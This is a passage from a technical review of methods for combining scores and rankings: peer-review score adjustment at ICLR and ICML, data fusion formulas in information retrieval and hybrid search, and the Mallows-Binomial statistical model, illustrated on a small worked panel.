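$$y_{ki}\ \ge\ y_{kj}+\varepsilon \ \text{ if reviewer } k \text{ ranks } i \text{ above } j, \qquad z_{ki}-0.5\ \le\ y_{ki}\ \le\ z_{ki}+0.5.$$

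The first sum measures how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, so minimising it pulls their scores together. The second sum measures how far the adjusted scores have moved from the originals, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first constraint makes the adjusted scores follow each reviewer's ranking, with a minimum gap $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The second constraint keeps each adjusted score within half a point of the original. If a reviewer gives a paper 7 and everyone else gives it 4, that reviewer's adjusted score can fall only to 6.5. The problem has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it quickly even for a large conference.

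A ranking that contradicts the scores could make the constraints impossible to satisfy. The first version of the paper assumed that this never happens. The published version deletes any pair that a reviewer ranked in the opposite order from their scores, on the grounds that reviewers sometimes make mistakes with the interface. Deleting these pairs gives priority to the scores, whereas supporters of rankings would trust the direct comparison.

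On the worked panel, the method deletes Judge 3's preference for A over C. With $\lambda = 1$, the remaining problem has this solution:

| Adjusted scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 7.80 | 8.50 | 6.50 | 6.55 |
| Judge 2 | 9.50 | 4.50 | 6.13 | 1.50 |
| Judge 3 | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.13 | 3.41 |
| Mean | 7.60 | 6.40 | 6.25 | 3.82 |

B and C originally tied on 6.33, and B is now ahead, partly because of the rankings. Even without them, the method would give B 6.40 and C 6.33, because it also pulls each judge's scores towards the others'. Judge 1's ranking of D above C widens B's lead by lowering C's mean by 0.08.

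Larger values of $\lambda$ move a reviewer's scores less towards those of the other reviewers. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the method only breaks ties. If a reviewer scored two papers 7, the higher-ranked paper gets 7.025 and the other gets 6.975.

Nobody observes the finer opinions, so Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by testing the method on coarser scores whose originals are known. They halve each score and round up, derive rankings from the original scores, and run the method on the halved scores and these rankings with 40 values of $\lambda$. They keep the value that best recovers the order of the original scores.

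### The test on ICLR 2017 reviews

Liu and colleagues tested the method on reviews from the ICLR 2017 conference, using 426 papers with three reviews each. ICLR had not collected rankings, so they derived them from its scores, which ran from 1 to 10. They treated these scores as the reviewers' true opinions and ranked each reviewer's papers by them, then halved the scores and rounded up to get coarse scores from 1 to 5. The reviewers were anonymous, so Liu and colleagues assigned the reviews at random to artificial reviewers with two to six papers each.

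They compared the method with two baselines. One uses the coarse scores unchanged. The other uses the rankings only to break ties within each reviewer's scores, as their method does when $\lambda$ is unlimited. The error is the share of review pairs with different original scores that a method puts in the wrong order, counting a tie as half an error.

The method's error was about 28% lower than that of the better baseline. The coarse scores left 32.2% of pairs tied. The tie-breaking baseline reduced this to 8.0% when reviewers had six papers each, but only to 23.2% when they had two, because a reviewer with two papers has few ties to break. With the full method, the share of tied pairs stayed below 3.4%. The method was only slightly better at recovering the sizes of the original scores. It also outperformed both baselines in simulations, and the results hardly changed when the number of papers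 rose to 2,000.

The test shows that the method can recover much of the order that a coarse scale loses, but it provides little evidence about whether the method would improve a conference's decisions. The rankings came from the same scores the method was meant to recover, so they contained no mistakes or contradictions, while real reviewers' rankings contain both. Each artificial reviewer also combined reviews that different people may have written, so the test could not show how well the method handles consistently lenient or strict reviewers.

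Liu and colleagues mention further risks. An adjusted score depends on reviews of other papers, so it could reveal to an area chair confidential information about papers outside their group. The method may be less accurate in fields where reviewers disagree more. Reviewers who are also authors could give competing papers lower scores or ranks.

### Adjusting averages across a conference

Liu and colleagues adjust scores one review at a time, while Wang and Shi adjust each paper's average score. Wang and Shi first combine all the reviewers' rankings into one order of all the conference's papers. Papers that never lose a comparison form the top tier. Wang and Shi remove these papers and repeat the process for the next tier, and they order the papers within each tier by average score.

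They then apply isotonic regression, which changes the numbers as little as possible to make them fit a given order. For example, if the average scores of four papers are 8, 7, 4 and 3 but the order puts the third paper above the second, the result is 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. Each paper's final score is halfway between this result and its original average.

Wang and Shi tested the method on simulated data for 6,538 papers, the number submitted to ICML 2023. Each simulated reviewer had a constant bias, which was between −2 and 2 points in the basic version. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of how far the estimates typically were from the true quality.

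| | Basic version | No bias | No random noise | Larger bias | More random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.850 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 1.077 | 0.948 |
| Adjusted with reviewers' rankings | 0.752 | 0.614 | 0.598 | 0.888 | 0.836 |

Using the rankings reduced the error by 12% in the basic version of the simulation and by 18% with larger bias, but increased it by 4% when reviewers had no bias. Each simulated reviewer's bias is the same for every paper and so never affects the ranking, which favours the method. Wang and Shi describe the method as an illustration without theoretical support.

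ICML 2026 used a related adjustment based on authors' rankings of their own papers. According to Su and Su, the conference applied isotonic regression to the average review scores of each author's papers to make them fit that author's ranking. If several authors included the same paper in their rankings, the conference averaged the results. Area chairs saw the size of the change in broad categories, but not its direction, and could reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The adjusted scores did not replace the originals.

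The evidence for the policy came from ICML 2023, where 1,342 authors ranked their papers for an experiment that did not affect decisions. The researchers adjusted one randomly chosen score for each paper and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. Su and colleagues report that the adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two papers, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors with 17.

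Authors may be less honest when their rankings affect decisions. An author who wants as many acceptances as possible could rank a safe paper low to help a borderline one. In May 2026, Su and colleagues reported that a randomised experiment on the effect of ranking length was under way at ICML 2026, and they expected results later that year. Reviewers have less to gain from dishonest rankings unless they are competing with the papers they rank, so the results may not apply directly to them.

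### Invented gaps and double counting

Critics object that conversion invents information. On a four-item panel, equal steps turn a forced choice between two equally good items into a gap of 3.33 points. Judge 1 scored C and D the same and A and B a point apart, but after conversion D's lead over C is as large as B's lead over A. Readers can't tell from the converted numbers which gaps came from a judge and which came from a formula.

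Supporters can reply that methods based on rankings also require a choice about how much each place is worth. The Borda count assumes equal steps between places, and the Kemeny consensus gives every reversed pair the same weight. The method of Liu and colleagues also limits distortion by keeping each score within half a point of the original. They acknowledge that the exact values within that range are arbitrary, and suggest that conferences could show area chairs percentiles instead.

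The other objection is that pooling counts the same opinion twice. If a judge's ranking repeats the order of the scores, reassignment reproduces those scores exactly, and adding them to the originals doubles that judge's influence. If this happens to every judge, all the totals double and their relative sizes stay the same. But if only Judge 2 had provided a ranking, A's lead over B would grow from 4 points to 10, and C would move from level with B to 2 points ahead. Double counting also makes the group result look more certain than it is, because an analyst who treats the converted numbers as new evidence would count six independent opinions from three judges.

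Liu and colleagues avoid most of this problem by assuming that rankings and scores depend strongly on each other. In their method, a ranking has no effect on pairs that the adjusted scores already order the same way. On the worked panel with $\lambda = 1$, the method keeps 17 of the 18 ranked pairs, and only Judge 1's preference for D over C affects the result.

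## Data fusion: merging scored and ranked lists in information retrieval

When several search systems answer the same query, engineers have to merge the results into one list, much as a panel has to combine its judges' evaluations. They can merge either the systems' scores or their rankings. Since the 1990s, information retrieval researchers have proposed many formulas for this and tested those that use scores against those that use only ranks.

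### Several systems, one query

A search system typically scores each document on how well it matches the query, sorts the documents by score and returns the top of the list. A metasearch engine sends one query to several systems and merges their results. Engineers also use fusion inside a single search engine, for example to merge a search of page titles with a search of the links pointing to each page. In terms of the worked panel, the systems are the judges and the documents are the items.

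Scores from different systems can be much harder to compare than scores from different people. *Analyses of Multiple Evidence Combination* (Lee, 1997) lists the scores that six systems returned for one query. One system's scores ran from 0.66 to 0.75 and another's from 6,326 to 28,643. If the scores were simply added, the second system's scores would determine almost the whole order.

The lists are also incomplete. A system might return 1,000 documents out of several hundred thousand, and another system's 1,000 will only partly overlap with them, so a fusion formula needs a rule for documents missing from a list. Public search engines usually show only the order of their results, without scores, so a metasearch engine has only ranks to combine.

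### Formulas that use scores

Most score formulas start by putting the systems on a common scale. Min-max normalisation sets each system's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. If system $k$ gives document $i$ the score $z_{ki}$, the normalised score is

$$s_{ki}=\frac{z_{ki}-\min_j z_{kj}}{\max_j z_{kj}-\min_j z_{kj}}.$$

In the early 1990s Edward Fox and Joseph Shaw tested a family of simple rules for combining such numbers. Two of them became standard:

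$$\text{CombSUM}(i)=\sum_k s_{ki},\qquad \text{CombMNZ}(i)=m_i\sum_k s_{ki}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of systems that give document $i$ a score above zero, and a system gives zero to any document it did not return. CombMNZ, short for "multiply by number non-zero", therefore favours documents that several systems found.

On the worked panel, the formulas give these results:

| Min-max scores | A | B | C | D |
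|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Judge 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| CombSUM | 2.17 | 2.33 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| CombMNZ | 6.50 | 7.00 | 3.11 | 0.00 |

B wins under both rules, although A had the higher mean score. Judge 2's scores span nine points, so normalisation shrinks Judge 2's six-point lead for A to 0.67. The one-point leads that Judges 1 and 3 gave B become 0.50 and 0.33, which add up to 0.83. Multiplying Judge 1's raw scores by 1/2, Judge 2's by 1/9 and Judge 3's by 1/3 before adding them would give the same order. One point from Judge 1 thus counts as much as four and a half points from Judge 2, which is a mistake if Judge 1 really saw little difference between the items. Like sorting, normalisation also erases the absolute level of the scores.

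CombMNZ is a poor fit for a panel of judges. Judge 1 gave C a 7, but because that was Judge 1's lowest score, it becomes zero, and the formula treats C as an item Judge 1 never returned.

Engineers also use z-score and sum normalisation. The z-score subtracts a system's mean score and divides by the standard deviation. Sum normalisation shifts the scores so that the lowest is zero, then scales them to add up to 1. On the worked panel, B beats A by 1.94 to 1.75 with z-scores and by 1.22 to 1.11 with sum normalisation.

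The weighted linear combination gives each system its own weight:

$$\text{Linear}(i)=\sum_k \alpha_k\, s_{ki}.$$

CombSUM is the special case in which all the weights are equal. Engineers choose the weights with training data, queries for which people have marked the relevant documents. A panel seldom has an equivalent, because nobody knows the right answers to its past decisions.

### Formulas that use ranks

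Aslam and Montague, in *Models for Metasearch* (2001), treated search systems as voters and applied the Borda count to them, calling the method Borda-fuse. In their version, last place is worth 1 point instead of 0, and the documents a system did not return share its remaining points equally. For example, if there are ten documents and a system returned six of them, the other four share 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 points and get 2.5 each. When every list is complete, as on the worked panel, the order is the same as under the ordinary Borda count, so A and B tie. Weighted Borda-fuse multiplies each system's points by a weight that reflects its past performance.

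Gordon Cormack, Charles Clarke and Stefan Büttcher proposed reciprocal rank fusion in 2009. Its formula is

$$\text{RRF}(i)=\sum_k \frac{1}{\eta+r_k(i)},$$

where $r_k(i)$ is the place of document $i$ in list $k$ and $\eta$ is a constant, usually 60. According to *Retrieval-Enhanced Named Entity Recognition* (2024), this value gave the best average result in the original tests.

With $\eta=60$, first place is worth 1/61 and second place 1/62, a difference of less than 2%. Appearing in several lists matters much more than ranking first in one. A document that two systems both place 61st scores 2/121, or 0.0165, slightly more than the 0.0164 for a document that one system places first and the other omits.

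On the worked panel, B has two first places and a third, and A has a first place and two seconds:

$$\text{RRF}(B)=\tfrac{2}{61}+\tfrac{1}{63}=0.04866,\qquad \text{RRF}(A)=\tfrac{1}{61}+\tfrac{2}{62}=0.04865.$$

B wins by less than 0.00001 because the step from first to second place is slightly larger than the step from second to third, which breaks the Borda tie. B would win with any positive $\eta$. The margin is 0.08 when $\eta$ is 1 and shrinks towards zero as $\eta$ grows, because the steps become almost equal and the formula approaches the Borda count.

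### Lee's test of scores against ranks

Much of the evidence comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, whose organisers give many research teams the same documents and queries. Each team submits a run, its system's list of results for every query, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. Researchers can then merge the runs and evaluate the result, often by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are closer to the top.

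Lee took six runs from TREC-3, each covering 50 queries, and merged them in all 15 possible pairs with min-max normalisation and CombMNZ. He then repeated this without the scores. In place of a score, the document in place $r$ of a list of $N$ got

$$1-\frac{r-1}{N},$$

so the tenth document out of 1,000 got 0.991. Scores did better than ranks in 14 of the 15 pairs, but by very little. Average precision over all the pairs was 0.343 with scores and 0.339 with ranks.

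Lee had expected ranks to work better than scores in some cases because of what he called the independent weighting effect. Min-max normalisation fixes the top and bottom of each system's scores but not how they are distributed in between. For one query, he plotted normalised score against rank and found that one run scored higher than another at every rank. A document in 200th place in the first run would therefore add more to the total than a document in 200th place in the second, giving the first run more weight in the merged list whether or not it is better. Ranks remove this effect because the same place is always worth the same number of points.

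He gave two reasons why the effect did little harm. First, a system that is worse on average can be better for a particular query, so the unintended weight sometimes goes to the better system. For example, the weakest of the six runs beat the strongest on 18 of the 50 queries. Second, CombMNZ favours documents that both systems found, whatever the shape of the scores.

Lee then looked for runs whose scores fell in clearly different ways. He chose four, two with similar curves and two whose curves differed from those.

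| Pair of runs | Shapes of the score curves | Ranks | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| westp1, brkly6 | similar | 0.3460 | 0.3525 |
| eth002, siems1 | similar | 0.2847 | 0.2859 |
| westp1, eth002 | different | 0.3495 | 0.3460 |
| westp1, siems1 | different | 0.3255 | 0.3166 |
| brkly6, eth002 | different | 0.3210 | 0.3164 |
| brkly6, siems1 | different | 0.2929 | 0.2842 |

Combining ranks worked better than combining scores in all four pairs of runs with different curves, and worse in both pairs with similar curves. This pattern fits Lee's explanation, but it rests on four runs, the differences are below 0.01, and Lee compared the curves on a single query.

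In 2005 D. Frank Hsu and Isak Taksa formally defined these curves as rank-score functions, which give the score that a system assigns to the item in place $r$. On the worked panel, after min-max normalisation, Judge 1's function has the values 1, 0.50, 0 and 0, Judge 2's has 1, 0.56, 0.33 and 0, and Judge 3's has 1, 1, 0.67 and 0. Hsu and Taksa showed through mathematical analysis and simulations that combining ranks works better than combining scores under certain conditions, and they suggested that the functions could help predict when fusion will work. A panel organiser could draw the same curves from the judges' scores, without knowing the right answers, to see how differently the judges spread their marks.

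### Borda-fuse and its rivals

Aslam and Montague tested their formulas on runs from TREC-3, TREC-5 and TREC-9, and on ten TREC-5 systems that another researcher had selected to be as different from each other as possible. They repeatedly merged the lists of 2 to 12 randomly chosen systems. Weighted Borda-fuse performed about as well as CombMNZ on all four data sets and beat the best of the merged systems on three. The weights mattered most on TREC-9, where the quality of the systems varied widely.

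This comparison does not show that ranks are as good as scores in general. The weights for Borda-fuse came from each system's average precision on half of the queries, information that CombMNZ did not use. The experiment shows that knowing which systems are good can make up for not having their scores. Aslam and Montague's other method, Bayes-fuse, used training data more fully. It estimates how often each system puts relevant and irrelevant documents at each rank, and ranks a document by

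$$\sum_k \log\frac{\Pr[r_k(i)\mid \text{relevant}]}{\Pr[r_k(i)\mid \text{irrelevant}]}.$$

Bayes-fuse beat CombMNZ on two of the four data sets, and did especially well on the ten diverse systems.

Renda and Straccia (2003), in *Web Metasearch*, found that the Borda count, despite its good reputation, was not competitive with score methods for metasearch, but that other rank methods, based on Markov chains, were. A Markov chain is a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, had developed several techniques for merging search engines' rankings.

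One Markov-chain method uses a random walk over the documents. At each step, the walk picks another document at random and moves to it if a majority of the systems rank it above the current one. Otherwise it stays put. An occasional jump to a random document keeps the walk from getting stuck. The method ranks the documents by how much time the walk spends on each.

On the worked panel, a majority of judges prefers B to every other item, so the walk leaves B only by a jump. It spends the next most time on A, then C, then D. The resulting order, B, A, C, D, is also the Kemeny consensus. Both methods count majorities for each pair and ignore how many places apart a judge put the two items. The walk method uses only ranks and still matched score methods, so the weakness that Renda and Straccia found in the Borda count cannot come simply from ignoring scores.

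### Fusion in hybrid search

Fusion has become common again because of hybrid search, which merges a keyword search with a semantic search. The keyword search scores documents by the words they share with the query, usually with a formula called BM25. The semantic search uses a neural network to turn the query and the documents into vectors (lists of numbers), and scores each document by how close its vector is to the query's. It can therefore find a page about sneakers for a query about sports shoes. Keyword scores have no fixed upper limit, while semantic scores often lie between −1 and 1, so hybrid search has the old problem of combining scores on different scales.

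Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, compared reciprocal rank fusion with a weighted linear combination of normalised scores on nine data sets. They gave the semantic search a weight of 0.8 throughout. They had chosen this weight using the first three data sets in the table, which were also part of the semantic model's training data. They measured performance with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Their smoothed version of reciprocal rank fusion replaces each rank with an approximation that keeps some of the gaps between scores.

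| NDCG | Keyword alone | Semantic alone | Reciprocal rank fusion | Smoothed version | Linear combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.309 | 0.441 | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.454 |
| Natural Questions | 0.382 | 0.505 | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.542 |
| Quora | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| NFCorpus | 0.268 | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
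| FEVER | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.721 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| SciFact | 0.698 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| DBPedia | 0.415 | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.512 |
| FiQA | 0.315 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The linear combination beat both reciprocal rank fusion and the better of the two searches on all nine data sets. Reciprocal rank fusion beat the better search on only five.

Part of the linear combination's lead could come from tuning, because its weight was tuned and reciprocal rank fusion was not. Bruch and colleagues then tuned reciprocal rank fusion on the same three data sets, with a separate constant for each search. This brought it close to the linear combination on two of the three, with scores of 0.451 on MS MARCO and 0.896 on Quora. On other data sets the tuned constants did much worse than the usual 60. On FEVER, for example, the score fell from 0.721 to 0.649. The linear combination's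 tuned weight carried over better to other data sets.

The smoothed version gives more direct evidence that the gaps between scores are useful. The smoothing works because a document's rank is a count of the documents with higher scores:

$$r_k(i)=1+\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\left[z_{kj}>z_{ki}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Bruch and colleagues replaced this abrupt switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual curve, so that a document with a barely higher score counts for about half and one with a much higher score counts for almost one. With $\eta=60$, the smoothed version did better than the original on all nine data sets. With $\eta=5$, it did better on six.

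Bruch and colleagues also showed that the choice of normalisation hardly matters if the weights are tuned. Subtracting a constant from all of a system's scores does not change the merged order, and dividing them by a constant has the same effect as dividing that system's weight by it. For any single query, a min-max combination with one weight therefore gives the same order as a z-score combination with another. Across many queries the match is only approximate, but it was close in their tests.

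When systems have fixed, equal weights, the normalisation determines how much influence each one has. No single normalisation has come out best. *Comparison of Normalization Techniques for Metasearch* favours sum normalisation after tests on three collections. In *Ranking-based Fusion Algorithms for Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC)*, França, Cunha and colleagues (2025) used fusion to choose labels for texts from sets of up to 670,000 labels. They tried six normalisations with ten fusion rules, and z-scores with CombMNZ did best on all four data sets. Panels almost always weight their judges equally, so the choice of normalisation matters for them too.

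### When fusion makes the result worse

Makers of search software disagree on whether to combine ranks or scores. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) reviewed the documentation of popular search software in September 2026. Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and LangChain recommended reciprocal rank fusion or offered no other method. OpenSearch averaged min-max scores by default, and Weaviate had switched its default from ranks to min-max scores after internal tests.

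Chauhan and Agarwal also measured how often fusion makes results worse. For each query, they subtracted the merged list's NDCG from that of the better of the two searches, and called a positive difference the fusion tax. In their tests on seven data sets, the best method was a linear combination weighted towards semantic search. With their main semantic model, it beat semantic search on average on every data set. Yet it did worse than the better of the two searches on 13–48% of queries, and worse than semantic search alone on 8–21%. Reciprocal rank fusion beat semantic search on average only where the two searches were about equally good.

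The main danger is that merging a strong list with a weak one can give worse results than the strong list alone. In *Balancing the Blend*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of different kinds of search on 11 data sets. On one, reciprocal rank fusion of two searches with NDCG values of 0.565 and 0.479 gave 0.608. On another, merging searches with values of 0.650 and 0.390 gave 0.604, which is lower than the stronger search's value.

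They also trace how this happened for a single query, "france second world war normandy", from someone looking for military events. Keyword search ranked a page about an American war cemetery third and semantic search ranked it second, so it scored 1/63 + 1/62, or 0.032. A relevant page that semantic search ranked first was missing from the keyword search's top ten, so it scored only 1/61, or 0.016. The cemetery page came first in the merged list. NDCG was 0.604 for that list and 0.784 for semantic search alone. The formula counts agreement between the searches as evidence of relevance, but here both had ranked an irrelevant page highly.

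### What the experiments combined

The data fusion experiments compare merging several systems' scores with merging the same systems' ranks. A system's ranks follow entirely from its scores, so they contain no extra information, whereas a human judge's ranking is a separate answer. The experiments therefore do not test whether using both rankings and scores is better than using either alone, although writers on judgement sometimes cite them as evidence that it is.

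The studies usually cited did not combine rankings and scores from the same judges. In 1995 Nicholas Belkin, Paul Kantor, Fox and Shaw combined several formulations of the same query. In a related experiment, which Lee describes, Fox and Shaw merged the results of three versions of one hand-written set of queries and two automatic sets. The best of the five runs had an average precision of 0.300, and adding up the scores of all five raised it to 0.334. Lee compared scores with ranks as alternatives, as did Renda and Straccia. Craig Macdonald and Iadh Ounis worked on searching for experts, and counted each document that a search returned as a vote for the people connected with it. Krisztian Balog and co-authors also worked on ranking people by the documents associated with them. In these expert searches the votes come from many documents, whereas a panel that collects both rankings and scores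 gets two answers from each judge.

Later summaries can also simplify the results. Chauhan and Agarwal cite Renda and Straccia for the finding that score methods beat rank methods when scores are available, but don't mention that the Markov-chain methods performed about as well.

Across Lee's 15 pairs of runs, the better run had an average precision of 0.299. Merging the two runs by rank raised this to 0.339, and merging by score instead added another 0.004, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came from having a second system. Merging all six runs by score gave 0.399, compared with 0.316 for the best single run.

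Lee also examined why adding a second system helps. Belkin and colleagues had argued that different systems find different documents, both relevant and irrelevant. Lee measured the overlap between each pair of runs as the number of shared documents divided by the average number in the two lists. The overlap was between 0.75 and 0.83 for relevant documents, but only between 0.29 and 0.44 for irrelevant ones. A document that both systems returned was therefore more likely to be relevant than one that only one of them returned.

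That explanation holds only if the systems make different mistakes. Aslam and Montague cite a similar conclusion by Bruce Croft, that fusion works best when the systems are accurate and independent and their outputs are compatible. A judge's scores and ranking are much less independent than two search systems, because they usually come from one reading of the same items. A judge who misunderstands a proposal will probably score and rank it wrongly, so agreement between the two answers is weak evidence that either is right, as it was for the cemetery page.

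The closest thing in this literature to a test of using both formats comes from Pati and Patil (2026), in *Parameterized Dense–Sparse Fusion for Hybrid Retrieval*. They merged a keyword search and a semantic search with a formula that adds a score part and a rank part:

$$u(i)=\theta\sum_k \alpha_k s_{ki}+(1-\theta)\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\eta+r_k(i)}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, and $\theta$ sets the balance between scores and ranks. On each of 20 document collections, Pati and Patil tried many settings on one set of queries, kept the best, and tested it on other queries. Mixing scores and ranks was the best setting on four collections, min-max scores alone on 14, and semantic search alone on two. On one of those four, the mix did worse than semantic search on the test queries.

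Even in the mix, the ranks had little influence. In the setting that Pati and Patil highlight, $\theta$ is 0.75 and $\eta$ is 20. Moving a document from the bottom to the top of both lists then adds at most 0.75 through the scores, but less than 0.01 through the ranks, because the reciprocal ranks are so small. In the mix they tried with the most weight on ranks, the same move would add 0.55 through the scores and 0.04 through the ranks. On one collection, SciFact, the mix and two formulas that use only scores all reached an NDCG of 0.779 on the queries used to choose the settings. We can therefore learn little from these results about mixes in which ranks have real weight, and nothing about ranks that come from a separate judgement.

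The worked panel shows how the two kinds of ranks differ. The table adds each kind in turn to the min-max scores. The ranks run in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last, and ties share a place.

| CombSUM totals | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 2.17 | 2.33 | 1.56 | 0.00 |
| Scores and the ranks that follow from them | 4.17 | 4.50 | 3.22 | 0.17 |
| Scores and the judges' own rankings | 4.50 | 4.67 | 2.56 | 0.33 |

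Adding the ranks that follow from the scores doubles B's lead over A, from 0.17 to 0.33, although no judge has given a new opinion. With the judges' own rankings, B's lead stays at 0.17 and C does considerably worse. Both changes come from the two ties that the rankings break and from Judge 3's contradiction over A and C.

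## Statistical models that keep both kinds of data

Any formula that adds scores to ranks has to set how many points one place in the ranking is worth. Supporters of joint statistical models want to derive that conversion from how judges make errors. They assume that each item has one hidden quality value, and that a judge's scores and ranking are two noisy signals of it. Each signal gets its own error model, because scoring an item and ordering a set are different tasks. The analyst then estimates the quality values that make all the judges' original scores and rankings most probable.

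A joint model needs no special treatment for contradictions. It keeps both of Judge 3's conflicting answers about A and C in the data, as two noisy signals that point in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues instead delete the contradiction, and reassignment swaps the two scores.

### The Mallows-Binomial model

Pearce and Erosheva built their model from two older distributions. For the scores they use the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of a certain number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. On a scale from 0 to $M$, a judge's score for item $i$ behaves like the number of heads in $M$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p_i$:

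$$P(z_{ki}=z)=\binom{M}{z}\,p_i^{\,z}\,(1-p_i)^{M-z}.$$

The item's quality is $p_i$, between 0 and 1, and its expected score is $Mp_i$. Pearce and Erosheva treat low scores as good, but the formulas here reverse that to match the worked panel. On a scale from 0 to 10, an item of quality 0.7 gets 7 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

For the rankings they use the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. It starts from a consensus ranking $\pi_0$ and makes a judge's ranking less probable the further it lies from $\pi_0$ in Kendall distance:

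$$P(\pi_k=\pi)=\frac{e^{-\theta\, d(\pi,\pi_0)}}{\psi(\theta)},\qquad \psi(\theta)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1-e^{-j\theta}}{1-e^{-\theta}}.$$

The divisor $\psi(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter $\theta$ measures how strongly the judges agree. If $\theta$ is 0, all 24 orders of four items are equally likely. If $\theta$ is 1, each reversed pair multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.37. For a partial ranking, the distance covers only the pairs that the judge ordered, and the product in $\psi(\theta)$ has one factor for each place the judge filled.

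One assumption joins the two halves: the consensus ranking is the order of the qualities $p_i$. Given the qualities and $\theta$, the model treats a judge's $n$ scores and ranking as independent, so their probabilities multiply. Let $S_i$ be the total score that the $K$ judges give item $i$, and let $D(\pi_0)$ be the total Kendall distance from their rankings to $\pi_0$. The logarithm of the probability of all the answers, called the log-likelihood, is then

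$$\ell(p,\theta)=\sum_i\bigl[S_i\ln p_i+(KM-S_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]-\theta D(\pi_0)-K\ln\psi(\theta),$$

plus a constant. The sum over items comes from the scores and the rest comes from the rankings. With scores alone, the best estimate of each quality is the item's mean score as a share of the maximum. With rankings alone, the best order is the Kemeny consensus. When the mean scores already follow the Kemeny order, both halves reach their best values together. Otherwise the model has to trade one against the other.

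For any given order, the best $\theta$ and qualities are easy to calculate. The best $\theta$ makes the expected distance equal to the judges' average distance from that order. The best qualities come from isotonic regression, so if the order puts an item above another with a higher mean score, both get the average of their mean scores. Choosing the order is harder, because the 18 proposals before the 2020 grant panel have more than six million billion possible orders. The problem is NP-hard, like finding the Kemeny consensus.

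Pearce and Erosheva find the best-fitting order with a tree search that builds it from the top, one item at a time. For each partial order, the search calculates a limit that no complete order starting that way can beat. It calculates this limit by assuming that every undecided pair will follow the majority preference, even if those preferences form a circle. The search always extends the partial order with the best limit, and it stops once it has a complete order that beats the limits on all the others. In simulations with up to 18 items, this exact search occasionally took an extremely long time. An approximate search, which picks the best available item at each place and then tries swapping neighbours, was generally no faster, but its running time was more predictable and it often found the same answer. The free R package *rankrate* includes exact and approximate versions.

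Analysts can use the bootstrap to measure uncertainty in the Mallows-Binomial model. They draw a new panel of the same size from the actual judges, allowing repeats, refit the model, and do this many times to see how far each item's place varies. The likelihood jumps whenever two qualities swap order, so it was not obvious that this would work. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *On the validity of bootstrap uncertainty estimates in the Mallows-Binomial model*, proved that the method is valid as the number of judges grows without limit.

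### The worked panel under the Mallows-Binomial model

The judges' scores for A, B, C and D add up to 23, 19, 19 and 11 out of 30, which puts A first. The Kemeny consensus of their rankings is B, A, C, D, so two orders are serious candidates.

| | B, A, C, D | A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Quality of B | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Quality of C | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Quality of D | 0.37 | 0.37 |
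| Total Kendall distance | 3 | 4 |
| $\theta$ | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| Log-likelihood, scores | −76.1 | −75.4 |
| Log-likelihood, rankings | −6.4 | −7.5 |
| Total | −82.5 | −82.9 |

Only one other order (B, A, D, C) has a total distance as low as 4, and it fits the scores worse than A, B, C, D. The rest have distances of 5 or more and fit the scores no better, so none of them can be the best overall.

Putting B first removes one reversed pair, which raises the log-likelihood by 1.03. But A and B then have to share a quality of 0.70, which lowers the log-likelihood of the scores by 0.64. The order B, A, C, D therefore has the higher log-likelihood, by 0.39.

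That lead is very weak, because the judges' answers are only about 1.5 times as probable under the winning order as under the other. Statisticians usually want a difference of about 1.9 units before they call a single extra parameter significant. If Judge 3 had given A a 6 instead of a 5, the two orders would be within 0.01 units of each other.

The bootstrap gives a similar result. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three judges from three with repeats, and B finishes ahead of A in 20 of them. In each of the other seven, Judge 2 is drawn at least twice. The model estimates the same quality for A and B, and the rankings break the tie. Likewise, two proposals reviewed by the 2020 grant panel had the same estimated quality, 0.563, but different places in the consensus ranking.

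### How the length of the scale sets the weights

In this model, the binomial distribution determines the weight of scores relative to rankings. A score on a scale from 0 to 10 counts as ten coin tosses. If the three judges had expressed the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, with Judge 1 giving A 80 and B 90, each score would count as 100 tosses. The penalty for putting B first would then rise from 0.64 units to 6.4, while the gain from the rankings would stay at 1.03. A would win by more than five units, even though the judges' opinions had not changed.

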